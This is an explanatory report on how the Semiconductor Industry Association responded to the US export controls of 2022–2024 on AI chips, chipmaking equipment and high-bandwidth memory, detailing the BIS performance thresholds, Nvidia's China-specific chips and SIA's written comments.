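# The Semiconductor Industry Association on the 2023 and 2024 US chip export controls

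## The chip lobby and the export controls of October 2022

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) is the US chip industry's main lobbying group. In October 2022 the US government restricted sales to China of the most powerful chips for artificial intelligence (AI) and of equipment for making advanced chips. It tightened the restrictions in October 2023 and again in December 2024. SIA responded publicly each time and also sent the government longer written comments. It accepts that some export controls are necessary for national security, but objects to controls that cover too many products or that other supplier countries do not match. It has warned repeatedly that such controls harm US industry without making the country safer.

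### Whom SIA represents

Five chip executives, including Robert Noyce of Intel and Jerry Sanders of AMD, founded the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA). Its own timeline includes a trade agreement meant to stop Japanese firms from dumping cheap chips, the head office's move from San Jose to Washington, and the CHIPS Act, the law behind the recent US subsidies for chip plants. SIA has often wanted the government involved in its industry, so its objections to export controls are fairly specific to those controls.

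The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) limits full membership to companies that design or make chips and have their headquarters in the United States, according to its *Join SIA* page. Foreign chip firms with a large US presence and supply-chain companies can join in separate classes. SIA says it represents 99% of the US industry by revenue and nearly two-thirds of chip firms elsewhere. The 2024 list on its *Board of Directors* page includes the chief executives of AMD, Intel, Qualcomm and Micron, and the general counsel of Nvidia, which designs the most widely used AI chips. Some of the companies that lose sales under the controls therefore help run the association that comments on those controls.

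China was the largest single market for US chip companies, with 36% of their revenue in 2021, according to written comments the Semiconductor Industry Association (2023) sent the government in January 2023. Overseas customers together accounted for more than 80% of sales. The 36% covers all kinds of chips, most of which stayed legal to sell. SIA wrote that the limits on AI chips "might only impact a sliver of the commercial market" at the time. Some members were much more exposed. Fortune (2024) reported that Nvidia had said China made up as much as a quarter of its data-centre revenue, which is roughly its AI chip business.

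### How the controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the export rules for commercial goods with military uses. Most of its controls are licence requirements. A company that wants to ship a controlled item applies to BIS, which decides under a published review policy. Under a "presumption of denial", BIS refuses the licence unless the applicant can show why its case is different.

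A list-based control applies to a described item, whoever buys it. BIS keeps a long list of such items, each with a code and technical limits, so a seller can usually tell from a product's data sheet whether it needs a licence. An end-use control depends on what the buyer will do with the item, even if the item isn't on any list. For example, an ordinary spare part can need a licence if the seller knows that it will go into a certain kind of chip plant. The seller then has to investigate the customer, which is slower and less certain than reading a data sheet. BIS also keeps an Entity List of named organisations that need licences for most purchases, and its "foreign direct product" rules extend US controls to goods that companies abroad make with US technology, software or equipment.

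An agency normally proposes a rule, collects comments and then issues a final version. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the October 2022 controls as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency collects comments. BIS (2022) said it skipped the proposal stage for the equipment controls because of an urgent need to counter China's actions. The rule took effect in three steps between 7 and 21 October, and the original deadline for comments was 12 December.

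### What the October 2022 rule covered

BIS gave mainly military reasons for the rule. It said China was using advanced computing to design and test weapons, including nuclear and hypersonic ones, to speed up military decisions, and to track its own citizens. It also argued that China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which removes barriers between civilian and defence research, made it hard for sellers to know where a product would end up. This argument explains much of the rule's breadth, because if sellers can't tell civilian buyers from military ones, a control that depends on their knowing about a military use will miss many sales.

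The main parts were these:

- New list entries required a licence to ship certain high-performance chips, and computers containing them, to China. Another new entry covered some advanced chipmaking equipment.
- A new end-use control covered items for supercomputers in China. BIS defined a supercomputer as a system with at least 100 petaflops of computing power at 64-bit precision, or 200 at 32-bit, within 41,600 cubic feet. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second.
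- Another end-use control covered anything under US export jurisdiction that the seller knew was for an advanced chip plant in China. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* (2023), from a Washington think tank, gives the thresholds: processors at the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or below, or with non-planar transistors; working memory (DRAM) with a half-pitch of 18 nanometres or less; and flash storage with 128 layers or more.
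- US citizens and companies needed a licence to support the production of such chips in China, even when the goods involved were not American.
- Two new foreign direct product rules, and an expansion of an existing one, reached goods made abroad. The expansion applied to 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List.

BIS would review most licence applications under a presumption of denial. But it would consider applications case by case for chipmaking items going to plants in China whose owners were headquartered in the United States or certain friendly countries. BIS expected about 1,600 extra applications a year from the chip and computer entries alone.

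### The two-part test for AI chips

The entry for AI chips, 3A090, set two conditions, and a chip needed a licence for China only if it met both:

1. The chip could move at least 600 gigabytes per second in and out, counting its connections to other chips but leaving out working memory.
2. Its operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation, came to at least 4,800.

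BIS later named the second quantity total processing performance, or TPP. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula as TPP = 2 × M × b, where M is the number of multiply-and-add steps the chip can perform per second, in trillions, and b is the bit length. The formula includes a 2 because each step counts as two operations. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits scores 300 × 16 = 4,800, and so does one that performs 600 trillion at 8 bits. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, its highest score counts.

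The condition on connection speed singled out chips that work well in groups. Developers train large AI models on hundreds or thousands of chips at once, and the chips must constantly exchange results. Fast links between chips made these products especially suitable for data centres and supercomputers (Fortune, 2023).

On 26 August 2022, before the October controls, the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to ship its best products, the A100 chip and the forthcoming H100, to China or Russia, according to a company statement in Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Export Rules May Cost Nvidia $400 Million*. Nvidia estimated that $400 million in sales was at risk in a single quarter.

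The October test covered only chips that met two conditions, so Nvidia could avoid it by changing one, and it reduced the connection speed. The A100 moved data at 600 gigabytes per second, exactly the threshold. The A800, a version for Chinese customers, moved it at 400, according to a Reuters report from November 2022 in The Express Tribune. The BIS entry also covered chips "programmable to have" the higher speed, so a software setting that customers could reverse would not have been enough. Nvidia's spokesperson told Reuters that the A800 met the government's "clear test" and "cannot be programmed to exceed it".

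Nvidia followed with the H800, a reduced version of the H100. Data Center Dynamics, citing Reuters, reported that Nvidia had cut the link speed by about half, to around 300 gigabytes per second, and that Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent used the chip. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), written by engineers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek who trained a model on the H800, instead puts the reduction at 900 to 400 gigabytes per second. It adds that the H800 was also weaker at 64-bit arithmetic, which matters more for scientific simulation than for AI. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that the chips inside the A800 and H800 were otherwise basically identical to the ones Nvidia could no longer sell to China.

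The slower link did limit its users. DeepSeek's engineers avoided tensor parallelism during training, which splits single calculations across several chips and needs a lot of communication between them. They designed the model so that each piece of text went to at most four of eight groups of chips, and they assigned up to 20 of each chip's processing units to moving data. Zhao and colleagues still trained the model, DeepSeek-V3, on 2,048 H800s and describe its performance as state of the art. That is a developer's account of its own product, and it can't show how much better the team would have done with H100s. But CSIS reports that BIS came to a similar view in 2023, concluding that the reduced chips allowed AI training very close to the cutting edge.

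### SIA's response, from "targeted" to "overly broad"

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) first responded on 7 October with the two-sentence *SIA Statement on New Export Controls* (2022). The association said that it was still assessing the impact and that it understood the security goal. It urged the government to implement the rules "in a targeted way" and together with international partners, to "mitigate unintended harm to U.S. innovation". It did not call the rules too broad or ask BIS to withdraw any of them.

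The written comments of 13 January 2023 are 17 pages long and much more critical. SIA described the rule as "among the most novel and complex" that BIS had ever published in its export regulations. In a summary of the comments, which the trade site EMSNow reposted, SIA called the rules "unprecedented in scope and detail". SIA had an interest in saying so, but the export-control office of Berkeley Lab, a US government research laboratory, also called the controls unprecedented.

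Much of the criticism concerned complexity. The regulations now contained nine types of foreign direct product rule, and SIA argued that only a small group of specialists could follow them. Foreign companies unsure whether the rules applied to them would remove US parts and technology from their products as a precaution, a response known as design-out. SIA suggested that this "psychological impact" might far exceed the direct effect of the rules. This is plausible, but SIA named no company that had done it and gave no figures. It offered to collect anonymous data from its members and pointed out that the government had none of its own.

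SIA's other main complaint was that the United States had acted alone. BIS had itself described the chip control as unilateral in October, and had promised to replace it if one of the international export-control groups adopted an equivalent. But it thought the danger too urgent to wait for allies. SIA replied that without them the rule would become "both ineffective and counterproductive", because foreign companies could make the sales that US companies had lost. Foreign direct product rules would limit those sales only for as long as foreign manufacturers kept using US technology, and the rules gave those manufacturers a reason to stop. If the allies did not join, SIA wanted BIS to license sales for civilian use wherever a buyer could get a comparable product, in similar quantity and quality, from a non-US supplier.

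SIA also made several practical requests:

- BIS should publish major rules as proposals first, and give companies time to prepare before they take effect.
- It should name the Chinese chip plants that the end-use control covered. Two sellers looking into the same customer could otherwise reach opposite conclusions, and the more careful one would lose the order. SIA preferred a complete list, which would also have relieved sellers of asking about any plant that BIS had missed.
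- It should replace the private one-year permissions for four foreign-owned plants in China with a public licence lasting at least two years.
- It should say whether the performance limits would stay fixed as technology improved. The national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had said that the United States must keep "as large a lead as possible", and SIA feared that fixed limits would eventually catch laptops, phones and cars.

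The last worry seems remote for the AI-chip entry as it then stood, since a laptop has little use for a link that carries 600 gigabytes per second to other processors. BIS had asked whether it should control a broader or different range of these chips. SIA proposed no other limits and did not mention the A800, which had been on sale for about two months.

By the summer of 2023 the US government was preparing another round of export controls, and China had begun to retaliate. Chinese regulators had put Micron through a security review that ended in a limited ban on its products, and in July China restricted exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chipmaking. CSIS describes both as responses to the October controls. The heads of Intel and Nvidia had travelled to China and argued publicly against further restrictions.

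The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Potential Additional Government Restrictions on Semiconductors* (2023), dated 17 July, was its sharpest statement so far. It criticised repeated steps to impose "overly broad, ambiguous, and at times unilateral restrictions" and warned that these steps could weaken US companies, disrupt supply chains and provoke more retaliation from China. SIA called on the US and Chinese governments to ease tensions, and asked the administration to hold off on further restrictions until it had consulted industry and experts on whether the current and planned ones were "narrow and clearly defined, consistently applied, and fully coordinated with allies".

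Most of the reasoning in the July statement was already in the January comments, where SIA had asked more politely for narrow, clear and multilateral controls. The warning about retaliation and the request for a pause were new. In October 2022 SIA had asked the government to apply its rules carefully, and nine months later it asked for no more rules until a review was complete. Its case for market access was weak in one respect, because the July statement called China the largest market for "commodity semiconductors" and the AI chips that BIS was restricting were not commodity products.

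On 17 October 2023, three months after SIA's statement, the administration went ahead with new BIS rules that dropped the connection-speed condition and brought the A800 and H800 under export controls.

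## The October 2023 chip rule and what SIA asked for

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), another interim final rule, dropped the connection-speed condition, which was enough to cover the A800 and H800. It kept the old performance limit and added a measure called performance density to stop buyers from getting around the limit with smaller or weaker chips. Most of the rule took effect on 17 November 2023.

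### How the new test works

The test uses total processing performance (TPP) and performance density. TPP is still trillions of operations per second times bit length. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's "applicable die area" in square millimetres. A die is the piece of silicon that holds a chip's circuits, and the applicable area is the full area of every logic die with non-planar transistors, the kind in advanced processors.

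An exporter can classify a chip in this order:

1. If its TPP is 4,800 or more, it belongs in the upper tier (entry 3A090.a).
2. If its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 5.92, it also belongs in the upper tier.
3. If its TPP is at least 2,400 but below 4,800, and its density is at least 1.6 but below 5.92, it belongs in the lower tier (3A090.b).
4. If its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 3.2 but below 5.92, it also belongs in the lower tier.
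5. Any other chip falls outside the entry.

The exporter must then ask whether the manufacturer designs or markets the chip for data centres. For a shipment to China, the combinations work out as follows:

| Chip | Data-centre chip | Other chip, such as a gaming processor |
|---|---|---|
| TPP of 4,800 or more | Licence | Notification |
| TPP of 1,600 to below 4,800, density of 5.92 or more | Licence | Neither |
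| Lower tier | Notification | Neither |

"Notification" means a new licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing (NAC). The exporter tells BIS about the planned sale, and the government has 25 days to decide whether it can go ahead without a licence. Upper-tier data-centre chips don't qualify, and BIS reviews licence applications for them under a presumption of denial.

The A800 has the same arithmetic performance as the A100, which Nvidia's specifications list at 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits. Its TPP is therefore 312 × 16 = 4,992, and the 8-bit figure of 624 trillion gives the same result. The A800 had been over the 4,800 limit since October 2022, and only its slower link had kept it legal to sell. Its die measures about 826 square millimetres, so its density is 4,992 ÷ 826, or about 6.04. That is also over the new density limit, but BIS would have restricted the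 chip without that limit. The H800 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, so its TPP is roughly 15,800, more than three times the 4,800 limit.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave conflicting accounts of the change. Its press release for the new rules, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023), announced that BIS had removed "interconnect bandwidth" from the test. But in the introduction to the rule itself, BIS told one commenter that it was keeping this transfer-rate parameter. The press release was right, because the legal text of the entry contains no such parameter.

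BIS said it added the performance density measure because buyers could otherwise order a larger number of small data-centre chips. Suppose a manufacturer cut the A800 design into three equal chips. Each would have a TPP of 1,664 and could pass a test based on TPP alone, and a buyer could install three of them to get the same total. But each would also have a third of the area, so its density would still be 6.04 and it would need a licence. The entry does have a minimum TPP, so a quarter of an A800, with a TPP of 1,248, would fall outside it whatever its density, although a buyer would have to connect four times as many chips.

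Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, came in just under the new limits. It performs about 148 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, for a TPP of 2,368, and its die measures about 814 square millimetres, for a density of about 2.91. There are two routes into the lower tier, one requiring a TPP of at least 2,400 and the other a density of at least 3.2. The H20 falls short of both, so it needed neither a licence nor a notification under this entry until the government imposed a licence requirement on it in 2025. Nvidia lowered the density by keeping the H100's large die while offering only about 15% of its arithmetic performance. Since link speed no longer counted, Nvidia could give the H20 the full 900 gigabytes per second, which it had reduced for the H800.

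### Why BIS tightened the rule

BIS wrote that it had learned of additional chips with "nearly comparable" ability to train AI models, though it did not name the A800 or H800. It was worried about military uses of those models, including target recognition, missile guidance and faster battlefield decisions. It also cited public reports that Chinese companies were buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres abroad.

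This second concern led BIS to extend the controls beyond China. The licence requirement for the most powerful chips now covered about 45 countries. BIS would presume denial for Macau and the 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and would generally presume approval for the rest. It also required a licence to send controlled chips anywhere in the world to a company if it or its ultimate parent was headquartered in Macau or an embargoed country. This meant a Chinese cloud company could no longer avoid the controls by building its data centre in a third country.

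In the same document, BIS answered comments on the October 2022 rule. It rejected the argument, which SIA had made, that only a small group of specialists could understand the controls, but it rewrote the performance formula after commenters found the old one ambiguous. It also defended acting quickly, writing that Chinese buyers could have used a six-month delay to acquire key equipment and stockpile parts. That is a good reason not to announce a product ban months ahead, but a weaker one for leaving definitions and filing procedures unfinished. Much of what SIA later asked for concerned those definitions and procedures.

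### SIA's statement of 17 October 2023

The Semiconductor Industry Association responded with a four-sentence statement on the day of the announcement. It said it was still evaluating the impact of the updated controls. It recognised the need to protect national security and called a healthy US chip industry "an essential component" of doing so. On this view, a control that reduces the industry's revenue also harms national security, and the government should weigh that harm against the control's benefit.

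In the third sentence, SIA warned that "overly broad, unilateral controls" could harm the US industry "without advancing national security", because they lead overseas customers "to look elsewhere". It has repeated this warning since. SIA did not say that the new rule was such a control, though few readers would have missed the implication. US companies lose the sale either way, but the control fails to restrict customers only if they can buy a comparable chip from someone else. SIA offered no evidence about whether customers could do this for AI chips.

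Finally, SIA urged the administration to coordinate more closely with allies so that all companies would have a level playing field. Coordination would address the concern that controls were "unilateral" but not that they were "overly broad", since allies can all adopt a control that is too broad. SIA had asked in July for a pause on new restrictions, but it did not ask BIS to suspend or withdraw the October rule. SEMI (2023), the trade association for the wider chip supply chain, was milder still, mentioning "the risks of unilateral and broad controls" and promising to keep evaluating the consequences.

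SIA next asked for more time to comment. BIS had allowed 60 days, until 18 December. On 26 October SIA wrote to Alan Estevez, the official in charge of BIS, asking for 90 days, according to *US export controls unsettle semiconductor industry* (Ma, 2023), an article in the state-owned China Daily. The chip company Broadcom publicly supported the request, and the National Foreign Trade Council (2023), another trade group, asked for the same new deadline of 17 January. BIS agreed four days before the original deadline, in the Federal Register notice *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, saying that commenters would benefit from more time and from its public briefings. The extension didn't delay the controls, which were already in force.

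While the comment period was open, SIA's vice-president for global policy, Mary Thornton, told a BIS advisory committee that uncertainty about future controls was "at an all-time high". Export Compliance Daily's *Export Control Uncertainty Is at ‘All Time High,’ Chip Industry Official Says* (2023) reports that she asked BIS to issue any new controls as proposals first and to give companies more detail about its medium- and long-term plans. She said companies need to know several years ahead what the rules will be.

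### The written comments of January 2024

The Semiconductor Industry Association filed 21 pages of comments on the chip rule on 17 January 2024. It repeated its general case about lost revenue and foreign competitors, but most of the document consists of specific requests. BIS had asked the public seven questions, and SIA answered five. It skipped the first, on what cloud companies should have to find out about customers who train large AI models, and the last, on whether the definition of a supercomputer would increasingly cover commercial data centres.

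SIA called the Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) licence exception "a novel, untested concept" that was "effectively a new license requirement". An ordinary licence exception lets a company ship after checking that the sale meets the conditions. Under NAC, the company has to file details of the sale and wait for a confirmation number. SIA also complained that BIS had published the rule before setting up a filing system or settling its review criteria, which left exporters uncertain for part of the 30 days before the rule took effect.

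SIA is right that NAC is a form of permission, but it is easier on the exporter than a licence because the review has a fixed length and the sale can proceed if no agency objects. An exporter making several shipments under one purchase order also has to notify BIS only before the first shipment. BIS expected about 3,000 notifications a year, compared with 200 extra licence applications, so SIA had some reason to fear repetitive paperwork.

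SIA suggested that BIS review a product and its buyer once and then accept annual reports, as it already did for some encryption products. It also wanted bulk authorisations, an appeals process, and permission for exporters to report shipments afterwards instead of giving notice beforehand. BIS described the exception as giving agencies a chance to judge the security risk of a sale. Reporting after shipment would have defeated that purpose, because the chips would already be in China when an agency read the report.

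SIA asked BIS to open NAC to data-centre chips with a TPP below 4,800, whatever their density. It argued that BIS had already accepted that such chips were less powerful when it exempted consumer chips below the same figure. SIA saw no "national-security-based or other logical reason" for treating density as decisive.

SIA did not answer the reason BIS had given in the rule. A chip made with the H100's technology could have a TPP of 4,799 on a die of about 250 square millimetres, and four of them would have a higher combined TPP than one H100. The consumer exemption doesn't help SIA's case much either, because BIS had limited it to chips that manufacturers don't design or market for data centres, where buyers assemble large groups of processors. However, SIA's change would not have freed these chips from all controls, because BIS could still have objected to a notified sale and required a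 licence.

BIS had asked how it could refine the entry to cover only chips that raised concerns about large-scale AI training. SIA proposed no new thresholds and suggested discussing them in a BIS technical committee. It also asked BIS for a mass-market exclusion for chips that shops sell from stock to anyone and that customers can install without much help from the supplier. SIA took the wording from an existing exclusion for software and argued that nobody can effectively control products sold this way.

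Consumer chips below 4,800 were already exempt, so SIA's exclusion would mainly have affected the fastest gaming processors. BIS required only a notification for those, so that it could see where they were going and prevent their misuse. SIA has a point that a government can't track every graphics card sold in shops. But its exclusion had no performance ceiling, so a chip's legal status would have depended on how retailers sold it, regardless of how useful it was for training AI.

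SIA expressed concern about the "unprecedented expansion" of controls to companies based on where they are headquartered. BIS had not defined "headquartered". SIA wanted a company's headquarters to mean the country under whose laws it is organised, which an exporter can look up. It also asked whether sellers could rely on a customer's website, whether they needed a certificate from every customer, and how often they had to check again.

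These are reasonable questions for anyone who faces penalties for a wrong answer, and BIS had itself asked what information exporters could get. But SIA's preferred definition, based only on where a company is incorporated, could have missed Alibaba and Tencent, two of the largest Chinese buyers of AI chips. Both run their businesses from China, but their parent companies are incorporated in the Cayman Islands. A list of named companies, or a test that also included where managers work, would have served BIS's purpose better, though it would have been less simple.

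SIA asked that when BIS licenses one company's product, it also fast-track licences for competitors' comparable products and, ideally, give all the licences the same start date. Device makers design their products around particular chips and rarely pay to qualify a second supplier, so a company that gets its licence a few months late can lose a customer for years. This is one of the few SIA requests that would protect its competing members from each other as well as from foreign rivals.

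SIA also asked for a public register of licences by product type, because companies had "no way of knowing" what BIS would approve "except through rumors" and market research. BIS had already noted in the October rule that the law generally requires it to keep licensing information confidential unless release is in the national interest. It might have been able to publish a register without company names, but in a market with few suppliers, readers could often have easily guessed whose product had been approved.

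BIS had asked for ideas about technical limits inside chips, known as on-chip governance. A chip that could not work as part of a very large group might no longer need export controls. In BIS's example, up to 256 AI chips could exchange data freely with each other, but their connection to anything outside the group would be limited to one gigabyte per second in at least one direction. Each chip would prove that it belonged to the group with a cryptographic signature, using a key stored in tamper-proof hardware. A customer could then train small and medium-sized models but would struggle to train the largest ones. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s would have made eight such groups, with only a very slow connection between them.

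SIA answered that such mechanisms would have a "chilling effect" on sales of US chips because customers would worry about privacy and US government monitoring. SIA also thought it "highly unlikely" that anyone could track semiconductors this way when the industry ships more than a trillion a year.

The worry about customers is plausible, since a buyer may distrust any restriction that a foreign government asked for. But BIS's example would limit communication between chips, not report their location or use. The trillion figure also covers every kind of semiconductor, while BIS was asking only about the AI chips and computers under its new controls. BIS had requested technical proposals, along with their cost, timing and likely demand, and SIA supplied none of these. Its members may have had a commercial interest in the idea, because BIS was offering to exempt chips that it would otherwise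 have stopped them from selling.

SIA approved of some of the rule. US export law treats sharing controlled technology with a foreign employee as an export to that person's country, even if the sharing happens inside the United States. BIS had left these "deemed exports" out of the new licence requirements and asked whether it should keep doing so. SIA called the approach "thoughtful" and asked BIS to extend it to two related categories of technology. SIA said the US chip industry would be short of 67,000 technicians, computer scientists and engineers by 2030, and that some existing licences for foreign specialists had conditions so strict that the employees couldn't do their jobs.

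### The corrections of April 2024

On 4 April 2024 BIS published corrections and clarifications to the October rules, which met few of SIA's main requests. SIA's 28-page reply on 29 April listed earlier points that BIS had "not yet addressed". Those on the chip rule included the meaning of "headquartered", the mass-market exclusion, a definition of a data centre, and the one-time review, bulk authorisations and appeals process for NAC. SIA also repeated its requests for even-handed licensing and wider relief on deemed exports. BIS also had not opened NAC to dense data-centre chips with a total processing performance below 4,800.

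The list omits some minor requests from January. For example, SIA pointed out that BIS had apparently left out several sub-entries for computers, and asked what "multiple exports" meant in the NAC procedure. SIA later thanked BIS for its April corrections, which may have settled these points.

SIA objected most strongly to a new position in BIS's revised answers to comments on the equipment rule. BIS wrote that if a manufacturer "restructures its supply chain to avoid a license requirement", it will need a licence anyway, and that doing so without one indicates an attempt to evade the rules. SIA replied that BIS had always distinguished evasion, which is illegal, from avoidance, which is generally allowed. In the large evasion cases SIA cited, companies had lied. Weatherford, an oil-services company, disguised shipments to Iran, Syria and Cuba, and the Chinese telecoms company ZTE used other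 firms to get US goods to Iran and North Korea. SIA compared honest restructuring to legal tax planning. It argued that BIS has no jurisdiction over a sale if the company has changed its suppliers so that no US item or controlled US person is involved.

BIS had tried to distinguish "legitimate" use of US parts in foreign products from transactions arranged to avoid a licence. It had reason to worry about a supplier that sends parts through a third country knowing they will end up in a Chinese chip plant. But a company can hardly tell from the word "legitimate" whether its own plans are legal, and BIS had treated avoidance differently before. When Nvidia openly designed the A800 to fall outside the 2022 limits, BIS responded by changing the limits. SIA asked BIS to withdraw the new language and, if it still wanted a broader definition of evasion, to propose one for public comment with examples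 of what would and would not count.

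## Chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory: the rules of 2023 and 2024

The October 2023 package also contained a rule that added more chipmaking tools to BIS's control list and required a licence to ship them to Macau or to a country under a US arms embargo, including China. The chip controls would have achieved little if China could buy the equipment to make its own AI chips.

### The shared tool list and the US-only controls

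The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) filed 16 pages of comments on the equipment rule on 17 January 2024, the same day as its comments on the chip rule. It acknowledged that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands had agreed on a list of tools that would need a licence for export to China. The agreement met part of SIA's request from a year earlier, because a Japanese or Dutch company could no longer freely take over an American company's order for a listed tool.

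But US companies were also still subject to the October 2022 end-use controls, which required a licence to supply or service even unlisted equipment at an advanced Chinese plant. SIA wrote that no other government imposed such a requirement. If such a plant wants a cleaning tool that isn't on the shared list, an American manufacturer needs a licence to sell and maintain it, but a Japanese competitor doesn't. SIA said companies from South Korea, Taiwan, Israel and the Netherlands had the same freedom, and that they would spend the extra income on research and eventually catch up with US firms.

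This argument is stronger than the one SIA made about AI chips, because SIA could name the competing suppliers' countries. It still didn't identify any specific tool or lost order. The US-only controls could also slow a Chinese plant even when substitutes exist, since a competitor can't easily take over maintenance of an American machine the plant already owns.

SIA listed the Japanese and Dutch laws that let those governments require licences for unlisted goods, in some cases by informing a company directly. It said these powers did not match the US rules. Even so, both governments apparently could legally have imposed some of the missing controls but had not agreed to.

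BIS had tried to reduce the disadvantage by presuming approval if a US company showed that a foreign-made tool performed the same function as its own. This was close to what SIA had requested in January 2023. SIA replied that the company would still have to apply, that many companies had waited years for licences, and that customers would prefer a supplier who didn't need one. It gave no figures for the delays, but a long wait mostly hurts the seller if BIS expects to approve the sale because the customer can buy an equivalent tool elsewhere.

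SIA asked BIS to persuade the allies to adopt comparable controls. All participating governments should:

1. control the same items;
2. offer the same licence exceptions and general licences;
3. apply the same licensing policy;
4. adopt the same end-user and end-use controls;
5. follow a "no undercut" rule, so that one government doesn't license a sale that another has refused.

The shared list partly met the first request. Common end-use controls would remove the difference in the cleaning-tool example, and the "no undercut" rule would address cases where officials interpret identical laws differently.

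SIA also suggested that the end-use controls were "arguably unnecessary" now that BIS had listed the most advanced equipment. American and Japanese companies would be equally free to sell the cleaning tool if BIS dropped the controls, and both would need a licence if Japan adopted them. Either change would satisfy SIA's demand for a level playing field, but the first would make it easier for Chinese plants to get equipment and the second would make it harder.

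Some of the smaller requests were easier to grant. For example, BIS controlled a wide range of goods if they were for use in developing Chinese chipmaking equipment, and SIA wanted an exemption for mass-market items such as laptops. It pointed out that foreign suppliers could easily replace such items and that nobody could effectively control them.

### The December 2024 package

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced its next set of rules on 2 December 2024. Its press release, *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024), lists new controls on 24 types of chipmaking tool, three types of software and high-bandwidth memory. BIS also added 140 organisations to the Entity List.

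BIS said the controls were meant to slow China's development of AI that could change warfare and to impair its efforts to build its own chip industry. BIS had described military and surveillance uses before, and it now also warned that advanced AI models could make it easier to develop cyber, chemical or biological weapons.

The new Entity List names included chip plants, toolmakers and investment companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in slides on the rules that 16 of the listed organisations would carry a new "Footnote 5" label, for those it connects with advanced chip production. SIA had asked BIS in January 2023 to name the plants that the end-use controls covered. BIS now cited such requests as a reason for the listings, but it didn't provide the complete list that SIA wanted. Sellers still had to investigate customers who weren't on the Entity List, and BIS gave them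 eight more warning signs to look for, including a physical connection between the customer's building and another where advanced chips are made.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), the main legal text, created two foreign direct product rules:

- The equipment rule covers certain advanced tools if the seller knows they are going to Macau or an embargoed country, including China.
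- The Footnote 5 rule covers a wider range of tools and parts if the seller knows that one of the labelled organisations is involved.

A foreign-made tool can fall under these rules if it is the direct product of certain US technology or software, if it comes from a plant that relies on equipment made with such technology, or if it contains a component from such a plant. BIS concluded that US tools were so common in chip plants that sellers should presume any chip was made with at least one. A single chip inside a foreign machine is therefore a warning sign that the machine needs a US licence.

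BIS explained that Chinese companies had kept buying equipment made outside the United States with US technology, or with components that depended on it. SIA had warned about foreign suppliers in January, and BIS responded by extending its controls to some of them.

However, it exempted most sales from listed countries, including Japan and the Netherlands. BIS reasoned that their governments belonged to international export-control groups and had the authority to control important tools themselves. South Korea, Taiwan and Israel were not on the list, but under the equipment rule a country could also earn an exemption by adopting equivalent controls. Even with the exemption, a Japanese company would need a US licence to ship certain tools from a factory in Malaysia to a Footnote 5 plant.

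Some members of Congress thought the package too weak. BIS had created a licence exception for older equipment going to certain listed plants that weren't making advanced chips, and initially only one organisation qualified. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party called this "yet another list-based approach" that would not protect national security, and was concerned that Chinese companies were already getting around controls on individual organisations. SIA wanted named plants so that its members would know whom they could supply, but buyers can also use a list to see which names to avoid using.

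### How the memory control works

An AI processor can calculate only as fast as its memory supplies data. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory chips that manufacturers place beside the processor, and BIS wrote that almost all advanced chips for AI data centres use it. Chinese-designed AI chips relied on imported HBM, so BIS expected an export control on HBM to slow China's production of those chips.

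The test uses memory bandwidth density, which is the amount of data that the memory can move per second divided by the area it covers:

memory bandwidth density = bandwidth in gigabytes per second ÷ area in square millimetres

HBM with a density above 2 needs a licence for export to China. BIS said that every HBM stack then in production exceeded this limit. If the limit had applied to bandwidth alone, a manufacturer could have avoided it by using more, smaller stacks at little extra cost. BIS had added performance density to the test for AI chips for a similar reason.

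In the original specification of HBM2, the second generation of the technology, for example, a stack has 1,024 data connections that each carry 2 gigabits per second, for a total of 2,048 gigabits, or 256 gigabytes, per second. SK hynix, a South Korean manufacturer, made a version that measured 7.75 by 11.87 millimetres, or about 92 square millimetres. Its density is 256 ÷ 92, or about 2.8 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, which is over the limit.

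A seller may be able to ship the HBM2 stack under a new licence exception for HBM with a bandwidth density below 3.3 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. The newer HBM3 standard allows 819 gigabytes per second. A stack at that speed would have to cover more than 248 square millimetres to qualify, about 2.7 times the area of the HBM2 stack.

To use the exception, the seller must have its headquarters in the United States or certain allied countries, and can't have a Chinese parent. The company that designs the finished chip must buy the memory directly, and the seller must ship it straight to the site that will package it with the chip. The finished product generally can't exceed the limits for AI chips. If the packaging company isn't from the United States or an allied country, it must send the finished products back to the memory seller, which counts the stacks inside. If the seller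 finds a discrepancy of more than 1%, it must stop further shipments until it resolves the discrepancy, and must report it to BIS if it can't.

The memory control doesn't apply to HBM that is already part of a processor. BIS judges such a product by the processor's own performance, so Nvidia could keep selling the H20 in China with its memory attached. The control instead affected Chinese chip designers who needed separate memory for their own processors. BIS would presume denial of their license applications, and presume approval for companies in China whose headquarters and ultimate parents were outside China, Macau and the embargoed countries.

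The South Korean companies SK hynix and Samsung made most of the world's HBM, and the American company Micron made most of the rest. If the control had covered only US products, Micron would have lost its Chinese customers to these two rivals. BIS avoided this by applying an existing foreign direct product rule to HBM made abroad. SIA's usual warning about foreign competitors is therefore weaker for this control, at least until Chinese companies can make enough HBM themselves.

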